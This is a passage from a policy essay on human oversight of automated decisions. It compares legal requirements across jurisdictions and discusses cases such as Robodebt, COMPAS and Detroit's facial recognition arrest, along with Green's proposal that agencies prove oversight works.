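| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Consumer credit directive | US model guidance (not binding) | California |
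|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | In regulators' guidance | Yes | Implied by the right to a review | Yes, to change the model | Yes |
| Competence | In regulators' guidance | Yes | Not specified | Yes, in modelling | Yes |
| Time | No | Only as general "support" | No | No | Implied by the duty to analyse |
| Independence | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Incentives | No | No | Bans pay tied to the number or share of approvals | Warns of conflicts of interest | No |
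| Proof that reviewers catch errors | No | No | No | No, only tests of the model | No |

Authority appears in every column, but it does little if reviewers are afraid to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisors could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to change it. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

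The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, is much more direct than the laws about the conditions reviewers need. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends giving reviewers enough time and making sure they need not fear consequences for overriding the system. It also recommends regular external audits of how far staff depend on the system, whether they have time to intervene, and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge the system.

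From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

The EDPS presents its paper as practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. A supervisor could still use the paper's recommendations to judge whether a bank's oversight is real, for example by asking for reviewers' caseloads and bonus rules as well as a list of people authorised to override.

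### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws and eight were policy guidance. The other ten concerned US risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare, including Allegheny County's. He found three approaches:

- Twenty documents restricted decisions made solely by automated means.
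- Fourteen emphasised that a person must have discretion over the decision.
- Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of them defined this precisely.

His first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. The Joint Research Centre's later experiment with bankers and recruiters supports this.

 

Human review does sometimes work. Green mentions that Allegheny's call workers noticed many of the faulty scores. At the bank Berg studied, independent risk managers roughly halved mortgage defaults, although they were reviewing a colleague's application rather than a machine's advice. The evidence gives more support to Green's warning against assuming that oversight works than to a claim that it cannot work.

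Green's second objection is that oversight policies legitimise faulty systems. Officials can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than people, then answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it can't affect sentences, and that if it does affect them, it has to be good enough for that purpose.

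Oversight can also shift blame to the person nearest the decision, whom Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

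These cases show how officials use human oversight to defend a system, but not how often an agency would have rejected the system if it could not have promised oversight.

### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. They would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since better review cannot repair a system that violates people's rights. They would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, agencies can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

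An agency that relies on reviewers would also need evidence that they improve decisions. Green suggests testing the arrangement first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners. The agency would keep monitoring reviewers after the launch. It would also publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve before the agency could use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already similarly requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

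At present, an agency can usually satisfy the rules by appointing a reviewer, and critics have to show that the review fails. Green's proposal would require the agency to show that the review works before relying on it.

The tests would have to include the backlogs and sales targets of the real job, and continued monitoring would have to count errors that reviewers miss as well as overrides. For private banks, a supervisor could replace the elected body, though small banks might need to share the cost of testing.

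### Dignity, appeal and accountability

A bank that found its reviewers added as many errors as they removed might still have good reasons to keep human review, because review has purposes besides correcting errors.

One reason to require human review is dignity. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Corrêa and colleagues argue that a person can respond with empathy to circumstances that a fixed standard would ignore, such as a student whose marks suffer because of problems at home. But a reviewer who never hears from the applicant offers little empathy. Empathy can also be uneven, and human judgement can lead a bank employee to refuse a loan because of a bad gut feeling.

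People also need someone they can appeal to. Handling appeals can take much less time than reviewing every file. If a bank refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants and 5% of those refused ask for a review, spending an hour on each case takes 100 hours. The reviewer also hears facts that the system never had, which makes the review more likely to find a mistake.

However, Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that a review may come after the harm has happened. A bank that relied on appeals alone would also leave almost all wrong approvals in place, because applicants contest refusals but hardly anyone complains about being approved for a loan, even if they later cannot repay it.

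The third reason is accountability. Software cannot pay compensation, and the threat of liability does not deter it. Corrêa and colleagues therefore see human oversight as a way to ensure that someone answers for an unfair result. Holding the reviewer accountable is fair only if the reviewer could have prevented the result. When the cause was an impossible caseload or a badly chosen system, the managers responsible for it should answer instead.

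Appeal and accountability can justify keeping a person in the process even when accuracy does not, but a reviewer who signs hundreds of unread files serves neither purpose. The two purposes also require different arrangements. An appeal needs someone who listens and can change the result, while accountability needs someone who controls the system and the workload.
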